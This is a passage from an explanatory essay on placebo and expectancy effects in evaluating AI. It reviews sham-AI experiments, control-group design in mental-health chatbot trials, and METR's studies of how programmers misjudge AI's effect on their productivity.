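Raveendhran and Foulk's results do not necessarily contradict Rubin's. Someone can feel that an AI understands her less than a person would and still be relieved that it will not think badly of her. Relief may matter more after an embarrassing mistake, and empathy more after a loss. A reply can also exceed low expectations without being as good as one from a human. Both sets of studies relied on what people reported soon after a short exchange, so neither can show which effect would matter more over a month of regular use.

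### Higher competence, lower empathy

Calling a system "AI" can improve some judgments of it and worsen others. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Markus Langer and colleagues gave the same system different names. People thought it was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", but in some situations they also thought it was less fair and trusted it less. This fits the studies of replies, in which people expect a machine to be capable but not to care.

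The direction of an expectancy effect depends on the kind of help being studied. People who know they are using an AI may overrate its help with puzzles but underrate the comfort it gives them. A chatbot for low mood offers both kinds of help, through exercises and sympathy. The teacher might expect expert advice from hers but little warmth, so her overall rating could go up or down depending on which she cares about more. Subtracting one standard amount for "the placebo effect of AI" could therefore make an estimate worse.

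The table compares experiments that misled people about what an AI could do:

| Experiment | Expectations before use | Ratings after use | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, puzzles that adapt to mistakes | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI, second experiment | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Kloft and colleagues, fake AI for letters | Higher | Higher | About 1% faster, but uncertain |
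| von Felten and colleagues, fake AI in a mouse | Higher | No significant difference on questionnaires | No significant difference |
| Klesel and Messer, model with three stars | Not measured | Lower | Not measured |

The effect becomes less consistent from left to right. People can easily expect a product to work well before they try it, when they have only a description to go on. Once they have used it, they can also draw on their own experience. Performance is harder to change, because hoping to recognise a letter does not make it clearer. Medicine has a similar pattern. Kosch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 130 trials that found placebo effects in what patients reported but not in objective measurements.

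Even ratings don't always change with belief. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings that did nothing, but von Felten and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up titled *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another study, in which people benefited equally from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Putting a problem into words may help so much by itself that it hardly matters who people think is listening.

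### From short tasks to months of use

The sham experiments measure the effect of belief only when there is no model, so they don't show that belief hardly affects what people achieve with AI. When people use a capable assistant at work, their beliefs affect how they use it. A programmer who thinks her assistant is excellent may give it harder jobs, explain them in more detail and keep trying when its first answer fails. A sceptical colleague with the same assistant may give up after one mistake. Their results could differ a lot, even though believing in a fake AI would not have made either of them click on targets faster.

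Belief could also do more damage with a capable assistant. Kloft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who expected a lot from a sham AI took bigger risks. This is harmless in a laboratory, but at work the same confidence could lead someone to send out a report without checking it.

Expectancy effects could weaken over time. Kosch's participants used the fake AI for well under an hour, and even then their opinion of their performance fell after they had tried the puzzles. It fell just as much without the AI, though, so they still rated their performance higher with the fake AI. Over several months, a programmer can see whether the code works, and advertising should matter less to her than on the first day. This is less true for mood, where a user has only her own feelings to compare with what she expected. People also tend to notice evidence that fits what they already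 believe, so someone who trusts her chatbot may remember the evenings when it helped and forget the others.

Beliefs about AI also change. Participants in the earlier studies mostly knew AI from what they had read or heard, whereas many people now use it every day. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that the effects they found may change as people gain experience. If people come to expect warm replies from AI, it will be harder for a chatbot to exceed their expectations, but they may also be less put off by an AI label. People who have had months of good results with one assistant may expect a lot from the next, and an experimenter can't create that kind of expectation with a paragraph of text.

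## What happens to chatbot benefits as control groups get stronger

Trials of mental health apps and chatbots usually last for weeks, so they can detect effects that a short laboratory task misses. But the benefit they report depends heavily on what the control group received. In the invented trial, the same 7-point improvement was 5 points more than people improved on a waiting list, 2 more than with a sham and 1 more than with a self-help book. Few real trials include more than one type of control group, so most of the evidence on how the control affects the benefit comes from trials of different products on different people.

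### Eleven kinds of control group

Researchers use the word "control" for very different things. "Treatment as usual" can mean anything from permission to look for help elsewhere to a full course of drugs and psychotherapy. To reduce the confusion, Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, sorted the controls used in trials of health apps into 11 types and graded the comparisons from Class V, the weakest, to Class I. They considered whether a control is meant to be therapeutic, how intensive it is, whether it matches the app in intensity and in how much people are likely to expect from it, and whether both groups receive it.

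| Class | Types of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | No treatment | A waiting list, compared with a virtual reality app |
| IV | Minimal placebo; minimal usual treatment | A list-making app, compared with a meditation app |
| III | Active placebo; active usual treatment; a less potent app | Antidepressants alone, compared with antidepressants plus a CBT app |
| II | A treatment outside an app that is not a leading evidence-based one | A weekend retreat, compared with a mindfulness app |
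| I | An app of similar strength; a leading evidence-based treatment outside an app; the same app without one part; an existing program to which the product adds a part | An app that trains mental control, compared with one that teaches problem-solving therapy |

Studies that remove or add a part reach Class I only for that part. If a mindfulness app beats the same app without its lessons on acceptance, the lessons are useful, but the rest of the app might still do nothing.

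These grades mostly measure how hard a control is to beat. Goldberg and colleagues reserve the top two classes for controls that are meant to help, so a matched sham, which is an active placebo, falls in Class III, below a weekend retreat. This ranking makes sense on the practical view, since an app that beats a good treatment is worth having. But comparing the app with a sham would reveal more about what the model contributes. Goldberg and colleagues also count the retreat as matched on expectations, although people who go on a retreat presumably hope for something different from people who download an app.

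A waiting list is a weak control, but early in a product's development it is a reasonable way to find out whether the product helps more than the passage of time. The result isn't directly comparable with one from a stronger control, because the two measure different things.

### Four ways to build a digital placebo

Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, looked at 313 comparative studies of software for psychiatric and neurological conditions and found digital placebos in only 68. The designers had disabled the active part in four ways:

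- In 48 studies they replaced it with something neutral. For example, an app that normally shows positive images showed neutral ones.
- In 6 they removed it. An app for psychosis displayed only a timer where the real version offered coping strategies.
- In 7 they substituted a different active part that should not affect the outcome. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) played a game that trained skills with little connection to ADHD.
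- In 7 they weakened it, for instance by keeping a brain-training program at an easy level.

Any of these can leave a sham that is too dull to be believable or that still helps people a little. People can even spend longer on the sham than on the product. In a trial for problem drinkers, people spent 31 minutes on a sham that gave brief information and advice about drinking, compared with 20 minutes on the real app.

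Designers could check for such faults before a trial starts, but Bos and colleagues found no study that had validated its sham first. A few cited earlier research in which the sham had shown no benefit. Of the 43 trials with results, only 11 compared how engaged or satisfied the two groups were. Eleven trials reported the difference between the groups but not how much the sham group had changed.

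In 23 of the other 32 trials, both the product and sham groups improved significantly, and the product group did significantly better than the sham group in 13 of these. Only the product group improved in 7 trials, and neither group did in 2.

That leaves 10 trials in which people improved about as much with the sham as with the product. Few of the researchers concluded that their product did not work. Most suspected that the sham had helped people, and some thought that their product needed to be more engaging or their trial larger. Scholten and colleagues, for example, tested a game that teaches anxious teenagers to manage their emotions. The control group played *Rayman 2*, an ordinary adventure game, and the researchers took care to equalise what the two groups expected. The researchers later suggested that ordinary games may teach some of the same skills, because players have to work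 hard toward a goal. Even if this is true, it is a weak defence of the product on the practical view, because an anxious teenager could play *Rayman 2* instead.

A tie between a treatment and a sham is easier to interpret when the trial has a third group. Teng and colleagues tested a phone exercise for anxiety that shows a threatening word and a neutral word together, then a letter where the neutral word was. This is supposed to train people to turn their attention away from threats. In the sham, the letter appeared in either place at random. Both the exercise and the sham beat a waiting list, but the exercise did not beat the sham. The placement of the letter, on which the theory behind the exercise rested, made no detectable difference among the 82 participants. Something else about the sessions may have helped, such as practice at concentrating or the expectation of feeling calmer, or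 being on the waiting list may have hindered people's improvement.

More recently, Gallegos, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, did test their sham before using it in a trial. The FDA had asked for a sham version of KIOS, an app that supports people taking medication for opioid addiction. The developers copied its layout and colours but replaced its personalised help with true-or-false questions about drugs, and its personal reminders with generic ones. Twenty-one patients used the sham for four weeks. Their depression scores did not improve, and 19 of the 20 interviewed had believed it was an active treatment.

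This is much better than no test, but it has two limitations. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the patients would have fared without the sham. Most patients also said the app would not change their drug use. They believed it was a real treatment but didn't expect much from it, and patients might expect more from the real KIOS.

### Improvement on a digital placebo

*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials that had used the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The 5,680 participants it reports are probably the placebo groups alone, since the trials enrolled nearly 11,900 people altogether. People on digital placebos improved by an average of g = 0.44 between the start and end of treatment. The average was 0.69 in trials of people with a diagnosed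 psychiatric disorder and 0.30 in trials of people who were not patients.

This improvement is the placebo response. Hosono and colleagues could not separate it from the placebo effect because they had no untreated groups. In the 37 older trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled, the placebo groups also improved by 0.44, but the untreated groups improved by 0.24. If digital placebos were similar, more than half of the improvement would have occurred without them. They may differ, though, since the older trials covered other conditions and treatments.

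People with higher scores at the start improved more. Each extra point on the PHQ-9 went with about 0.05 standard deviations more improvement. This might suggest that placebos work better for people with worse depression, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Suppose that scores on two occasions have a correlation of r and the same spread, and that nobody's underlying condition changes on average. Then:

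expected fall = (1 − r) × (first score − population average)

In an invented example, the population average is 5 and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.8. Someone who first scores 10 should then fall by 1 point, and someone who first scores 20 should fall by 3, so each extra point at the start adds 0.2 points to the expected fall. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that is 0.04 standard deviations, close to what the trials found. The formula applies across trials only if they recruit from the same population with different cut-offs, but the example shows that the pattern could arise without any placebo effect. Hosono and colleagues also warn that regression to the mean may explain part of it.

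Another of their comparisons suggests that belief may not be the main cause. In 9 of the 30 trials, only the investigators or assessors were blinded. Placebo groups in these trials improved by 0.47, compared with 0.54 when participants were blinded too and 0.35 when only participants were blinded. If most of the improvement came from believing that the app was the real treatment, participants who could know it was not should have improved clearly less. However, the estimates are imprecise, and someone who knows that an app is only the control may still hope to benefit from it.

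Rothman and colleagues (2025) ran this collection's largest double-blind trial of people with a psychiatric disorder. For six weeks, 386 people used either CT-152, an app for depression, or a placebo app with neutral content in place of the active part. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot settle the question either.

### Trying to create expectations with a placebo app

In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo*, Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) tried to raise expectations directly. On each of 20 days, 132 healthy volunteers in Switzerland, most of them students, played a two-minute video on their phones. On some days the video showed a plain green picture, and on others it supposedly played a tone too soft to hear.

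The researchers told one group that green light and soft tones affect a part of the brain involved in unpleasant emotions. They told a second group nothing about a benefit, but the app gave these participants fake analyses of their selfies, reporting that their mood and stress had improved. A third group got both the explanation and the fake feedback, and a control group got neither.

Expectations fell in all four groups. The median score for how credible people found the programme dropped from 16 to 9, and the score for how much they expected to improve dropped from 11 to 7. Expectations fell least among people who had received both the explanation and the feedback, and among people who had received neither. Giving only one seems to have been worse than giving none, perhaps because it led people to expect a benefit that they then didn't notice. The paper doesn't report whether anyone's mood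 changed.

A short description was enough to raise expectations of the fake AI in the puzzle and mouse experiments, but people used those systems only briefly. In a longer trial, a sham has to stay believable for weeks. If the teacher's chatbot keeps surprising her while the sham repeats itself, the two groups' expectations could grow far apart even if they were equal at the start. Part of the chatbot's lead would then come from expectations, and researchers who measured these only on the first day would not detect the change.

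### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

The first trials of generative chatbots have mostly used the weakest controls on the scale. Heinz and colleagues (2025), for example, compared the therapy chatbot Therabot with a waiting list, which is a Class V control.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, added ordinary ChatGPT as a much stronger comparison. They randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups for three weeks. One group was to have nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small step that would improve their situation. Another was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

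The table gives the differences in improvement as effect sizes. A positive number means that the first group named did better.

| Outcome | ChatMind over questionnaires only | ChatGPT over questionnaires only | ChatMind over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Depression severity and impairment | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

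Only the first two figures in the top row are statistically significant. ChatMind's lead on the PHQ-9 was 2.67 points over questionnaires alone but 0.19 points over ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with ChatGPT runs from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse, so the therapeutic design could account for nearly all of ChatMind's benefit or could have reduced it.

ChatGPT is a Class I control if it is seen as a rival product of similar strength, and a Class III control if it is seen as a cruder version of the same thing, which Kuta and colleagues expected to do less well. It is not a placebo in either case. Both groups talked to a generative model about their problems, so a tie between them does not show how much a model contributes.

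The chatbots' lead over questionnaires is also hard to interpret because everyone knew which group they were in. People in the questionnaire group had signed up for a study of AI therapy, then were told that for three weeks they could not use it or any other chatbot for psychological help. Even with the advantage this gave the chatbots, neither one's lead reached 3.3 points, which the paper gives as roughly the smallest improvement in PHQ-9 scores that matters to patients.

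The sample was probably unusually hopeful too. Kuta and colleagues recruited through online advertisements and a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. Participants' average attitude to AI was 3.05 on a scale from 1 (sceptical or negative) to 4 (enthusiastic), and the more positive ones were more likely to complete the final survey. Such people resemble those who would choose a chatbot themselves, so the sample suits the practical view. But the results may not apply to someone who asked her health service for a therapist and was given a chatbot. Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies a dropout rate of about 37%, but one of its tables gives 52%.

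### Conversation against journaling

A conversation with AI also gets people to put their thoughts into words, which may help by itself. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared chatting with AI to writing a journal. In the chat group, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes each on topics such as gratitude, regret or a time they felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote for about a minute on each of twelve such topics. After each topic, everyone rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

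People were happier after chatting with the AI than after writing in a journal. The difference was significant on nine of the twelve topics and largest for the saddest ones. To check whether the two groups had approached the task differently, the researchers compared the journal entries with the first chat messages, which people wrote before seeing any reply. The entries and messages were similar in length and tone. This counts against the idea that the novelty of AI had already cheered people up, though their beliefs about AI could still have affected how they received the replies.

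Heffner and colleagues explain the difference by changes in tone. They had a language model score each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), then compared a person's first message with a neutral 5, and later messages with the first. Someone who opens with a 2 and ends with a 6 starts 3 points below neutral and finishes 4 points above their first message. In the researchers' model, happiness depends on both changes, so a later rise can offset a negative start, which can't happen in a single journal entry. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, and on sad topics users' messages gradually became more positive too.

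This is a plausible account of how the text itself could help, but cheerful messages could also reflect a mood that was already lifting. Timing is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The writers gave their rating after about one minute with a painful memory, and the chatters after about five. The first minute may be the worst whatever people do next. The total time in the two groups was similar, but a fairer comparison would have matched the time before each rating. The researchers chose journaling because it has known benefits, but a minute per topic is very little.

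### Advice against a chat about hobbies

The closest equivalent to the sham chatbot that talks about films is in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 British adults chose one area of their lives (health, career or relationships) and answered questions about it. Each person was then randomly assigned to one of nine groups, all of which had 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. In eight groups, the model gave advice about the chosen area, under varying instructions. In the ninth, people talked with it about their hobbies and interests.

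The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who received personal advice scored 0.09 lower right after the conversation than people who chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, this interval rules out even a small lasting advantage for the advice. Around 95% of participants returned for the second session, so dropout is unlikely to have hidden such an advantage.

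About 76% of participants in the advice groups said at the second session that they had followed the advice. When asked whether it had made them feel better, they gave answers no more favourable than those of the hobby group.

People who had followed their chatbot's suggestions rated the benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. This pattern was just as strong in the hobby group, so it is not clear evidence that the advice itself worked. Following any suggestion, even one about a hobby, may do people good. People who are ready to change something in their lives may also be more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Luettgau and colleagues add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

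Personalisation made a small difference. In half of the advice groups, the model could see the person's demographic details and earlier answers. People in these groups followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at the second session was 0.05 higher than in the groups with generic advice. Because both sets of groups discussed the same kinds of problem with the same model, this comparison comes closer to isolating an effect of the system itself. Replies that mention personal details may also make an AI seem cleverer, though, so people's beliefs about it could still contribute to the difference. Even personalised advice did no better than the hobby chat, and it may only have made up for the unpleasantness of spending 20 minutes on a problem.

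The hobby chat controls for many factors. Both groups talked to the same model, with the same fluency and friendliness, for the same length of time. Both knew they were talking to an AI, answered the same questionnaires and waited equally long for the second session.

The hobby chat does not control for topic. Talking about a favourite game is more pleasant than talking about a failing relationship, which could explain why the hobby group felt better at first. The groups may also have had different expectations, since people who chat about gardening have less reason to expect their lives to improve. The chatbot also gave the hobby group advice, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed it.

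Most importantly, both groups had a working model and knew it (m = 1 and b = 1 in the earlier notation). The trial therefore tests the effect of personal advice and cannot measure the effect of talking with AI compared with having no conversation. Well-being had returned to roughly its starting level by the second session, so neither kind of chat seems to have produced a large lasting gain. But because everyone had a conversation, the researchers could not tell whether people would have felt slightly worse without one.

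This result should worry a company that sells personal advice, because a chat without personal advice did just as well. A common-factors theorist could reply that both groups got what matters, a friendly and attentive conversation. On either view, the trial is limited because it tested one short conversation with a model that is now far behind the best. Its participants also came from the general population, and people in real distress would have more room to improve.

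### Do effects shrink across many trials?

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 trials with adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced mental distress by 0.35 standard deviations more than the controls did. In trials with active controls, however, chatbots had no significant advantage, and the effect was significantly smaller than in trials with passive controls or with information such as an e-book. An earlier meta-analysis of smartphone programmes for anxiety, cited by Stalujanis and colleagues, also found smaller effects against active controls.

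But the "active" controls in the chatbot review include treatment as usual. If that treatment is minimal, one of the simplified schemes that Goldberg and colleagues propose would count it as passive, so two reviewers could classify the same trial's control group differently. Feng and colleagues also excluded trials in which the control group used another chatbot, which made comparisons like those with ChatGPT or the hobby chat ineligible. Most of the chatbots followed fixed rules, and only three of the trials tested a generative one.

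Feng and colleagues also followed standard guidance by merging the control groups in trials that had several. In the invented trial, this would combine a waiting list that improved by 2 points with a sham that improved by 5. If the groups were equally large, the merged control would have improved by 3.5 points, and the chatbot's lead over it would also be 3.5 points. That lead doesn't measure the chatbot's benefit over either waiting or the sham. Merging also discards the most useful information, because trials with several controls can show whether the benefit shrinks against a stronger control when the product and the kind of participants stay the same.

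A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), pooled 10 trials of chatbots that teach CBT and found the reverse of the expected pattern.

| Control group | Trials | Chatbot's advantage on depression (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | 0.53 |
| Waiting list | 3 | 0.19 |
| Conventional care | 2 | 0.09 (not significant) |

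Chatbots showed a larger advantage over self-help books than over waiting lists, but probably not because people do better on a waiting list than with a book. Four of the five trials with books had participants with an average age under 27, and chatbots had much larger effects in the younger samples (0.58) than in the older ones (0.17). The larger advantage over books may therefore be due to the participants being students. The waiting-list figure depends heavily on a single trial in Malawi, which supplied 487 of the 814 participants and found an effect of only 0.07. The other two trials must have found much larger effects. Yuan and colleagues urge caution because each group contains so few trials.

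So we cannot use the averages to estimate how much of a chatbot's benefit a better control would remove. Comparisons within a trial are more informative, because the product and recruitment stay the same. ChatMind's advantage was 0.47 over questionnaires but only 0.03 over ChatGPT, and Teng's anxiety exercise beat a waiting list but not its sham. Both results are consistent with stronger controls reducing the benefit, but both trials were small. They also used quite different controls, since the sham lacked the exercise's supposed active ingredient, while ChatGPT may have contained most of ChatMind's.

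### How long the benefit lasts

A product's lead over a control group can shrink over time because its users lose their gains or because the control group catches up. In the trial of advice and hobbies, the early benefit of talking about hobbies disappeared within two to three weeks. In the breakup trial, the control group caught up. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which still helps someone who would otherwise feel miserable for another three weeks.

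Neither an improvement that fades nor one that lasts is good evidence for or against a placebo effect. Real effects can fade, as a painkiller's does. A single 20-minute conversation, even with an excellent therapist, would probably not change someone's well-being for weeks. But a lasting improvement may have nothing to do with the product, because people who recover naturally often stay well.

A comparison with a sham over the same period would be more useful, but few trials provide one. Bos and colleagues mention a trial by Deady and colleagues in which an online programme for people with both depression and alcohol problems did better than its sham at first, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. There is even less evidence for chatbots. Only 4 of the 10 trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled followed people after treatment ended, two for one month and two for three, and the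 follow-up times varied too much to combine the results. Kuta and colleagues stopped measuring when the three-week treatment ended.

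## Whether users can tell how much AI helped them

Most of the chatbot trials relied on questionnaires that ask people how they feel. Many surveys of AI users ask how much the AI helped, which is harder to answer. The teacher would need to know how she would have felt after two weeks without her chatbot, and she can't find that out. Researchers can check such judgments only when they also have an objective measure, such as lung function or the hours a task took.

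### Relief without better breathing

Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, tested asthma patients under four conditions on separate visits, in random order: an inhaler with albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. Each patient went through all four conditions three times. At each visit, the researchers repeatedly measured how much air the patient could blow out in one second, over a period of two hours. Patients also rated their improvement on a scale from none to complete. The results are averages for the 39 patients who finished.

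| | Drug inhaler | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured increase in air blown out | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |

Subtracting the untreated condition's results from the placebo inhaler's gives a placebo effect of 0.4 percentage points on the breathing test and 24 points on patients' own ratings. The drug beat the placebo inhaler by 12.6 points on the breathing test but by only 5 on the ratings, and the 5-point difference was not statistically significant. A patient judging by how she felt could hardly have told which inhaler contained the drug.

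Patients may have felt less breathless after a placebo, or they may have said so to be polite. Wechsler and colleagues think politeness is unlikely because patients reported some improvement even after no treatment, when patients trying to please the researchers should have reported none. This argument is weak because the scale did not let patients report getting worse, so even random answers would have averaged out as an improvement.

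Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche have looked for the same pattern across medicine. Their *Is the Placebo Powerless* (2001) covered 130 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment, and it counted a conversation as a possible placebo. This appears to be the meta-analysis that Kosch and colleagues cite. *Is the placebo powerless?* (2004) added 52 trials. Their later Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, has results from 202 trials. Among its trials that measured outcomes on a scale, placebos had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations on what patients reported and 0.13 on what observers reported.

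The contrast is less clear than it appears from these two numbers. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, placebos reduced the risk of a bad result by about 7% whether patients or observers reported it. Only 16 of the 202 trials had a low risk of bias. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche warn that a placebo's effect on symptoms is hard to distinguish from biased reporting. They found larger effects in trials that had not told patients they might receive a placebo. This may matter for AI products, since customers have no reason to suspect that they are using a sham.

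Self-reports can improve even when people know that a treatment is inactive. *Open-label placebos* pooled experiments in which healthy volunteers knowingly took a placebo. It found a small to medium effect on self-reports and none on objective outcomes, but the evidence was of low or very low quality.

### Programmers who felt faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared how much programmers believed AI helped them with its measured effect. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then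 randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

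The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The trial is therefore better evidence that these programmers misjudged the effect of AI than of how much AI slowed them down.

The participants could predict fairly well which tasks would be long. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, both with AI and without it. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem to go faster, although the trial did not test this.

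The measured times also came from the programmers, who noted how long they had spent on each task. That is much easier to judge than how much difference AI had made. Since they thought AI was saving them time, any bias would probably have shortened the times they noted for tasks with AI, so it is unlikely to have created the slowdown.

The 20% saving that the programmers imagined was an error in self-report, 39 percentage points away from the change in the times they recorded. A placebo effect on output would mean that believing in the AI changed how fast they worked. The trial could not test for this because it had no sham AI, and the programmers always knew whether they were allowed to use the real one. In the earlier notation, it compared Y(1,1) with Y(0,0), so the 19% slowdown includes the effects of both the model and the belief.

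The programmers' belief that AI would help may still have contributed to the slowdown. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely causes. The programmers could work without AI on any task, but someone who expects AI to help may keep prompting it after it has stopped being useful.

The slowdown result is now out of date. By May 2026, AI agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks (METR, 2026). A programmer who uses AI to finish a week's work overnight can probably tell that it saved her time, though she could still misjudge how much.

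### How expectations decide who and what enters a study

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

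METR nevertheless thinks the real saving was larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

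Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 27%. If she leaves three of the four tasks that suit AI best out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining seven is only 13%. Even if the experiment measures those seven perfectly, it would underestimate the average saving across all ten by about half.

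Withholding tasks in this way keeps the comparison fair, because it happens before the random assignment and affects both conditions equally, but it limits the result to work that people are willing to do without AI. Dropping tasks after the assignment is worse, because the two conditions then contain different kinds of work. One programmer in METR's experiment completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If others gave up only on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short and the time saved by AI too small.

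METR's argument assumes that programmers can predict where AI will help. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second experiment by the blogger TFD (2026), supports it. TFD estimates that AI made programmers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, and programmers are unlikely to be completely wrong when they expect a difference as large as 2 hours against 20.

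METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some programmers from taking part, whatever they thought of AI. Those who left an agent running while they worked on something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. It seems right that programmers are faster with these models, but how much faster remains uncertain.

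A study can also make AI look better than it is by attracting people who expect a lot from it, as in the ChatMind trial, whose participants were unusually hopeful. Studies that offer a new AI tool tend to attract such people, but the same people may avoid studies that ask them to give up tools they already have.

### Faster work and more valuable work

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

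People could give both answers without exaggerating. AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them even though they are not very important. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but adds little to the project.

METR's article on measuring productivity works through a case that shows how far speed and value can diverge. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change five, so she produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day. AI cuts a code change to one hour, and she now produces 4 of each. Suppose the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes. Three honest calculations then give three different answers:

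- Her old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, so she is 1.67 times as fast.
- Her new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI, so she is 3 times as fast.
- The value of her day has risen from 1.79 to 4, which is 2.24 times as much.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the answers always come in this order:

speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

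One assumption is that people know how much AI speeds up each task. If they are wrong, as the programmers in METR's first trial were, they may spend their time on the wrong tasks, and the order can fail.

Speedups on tasks that people chose to give to AI are a poor guide to the overall benefit. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher who made them thinks the true productivity gains were much lower.

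The reported gains in value may be too high as well. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, they may have overcorrected, or AI may have been less useful for their kind of work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI.

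### Counting what programmers produce

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

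More code does not always lead to more finished software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study by Demirer and colleagues in which the gains from AI were smaller for projects and releases than for commits, the individual changes programmers save. App marketplaces also had more new applications, but total application use did not rise to match.

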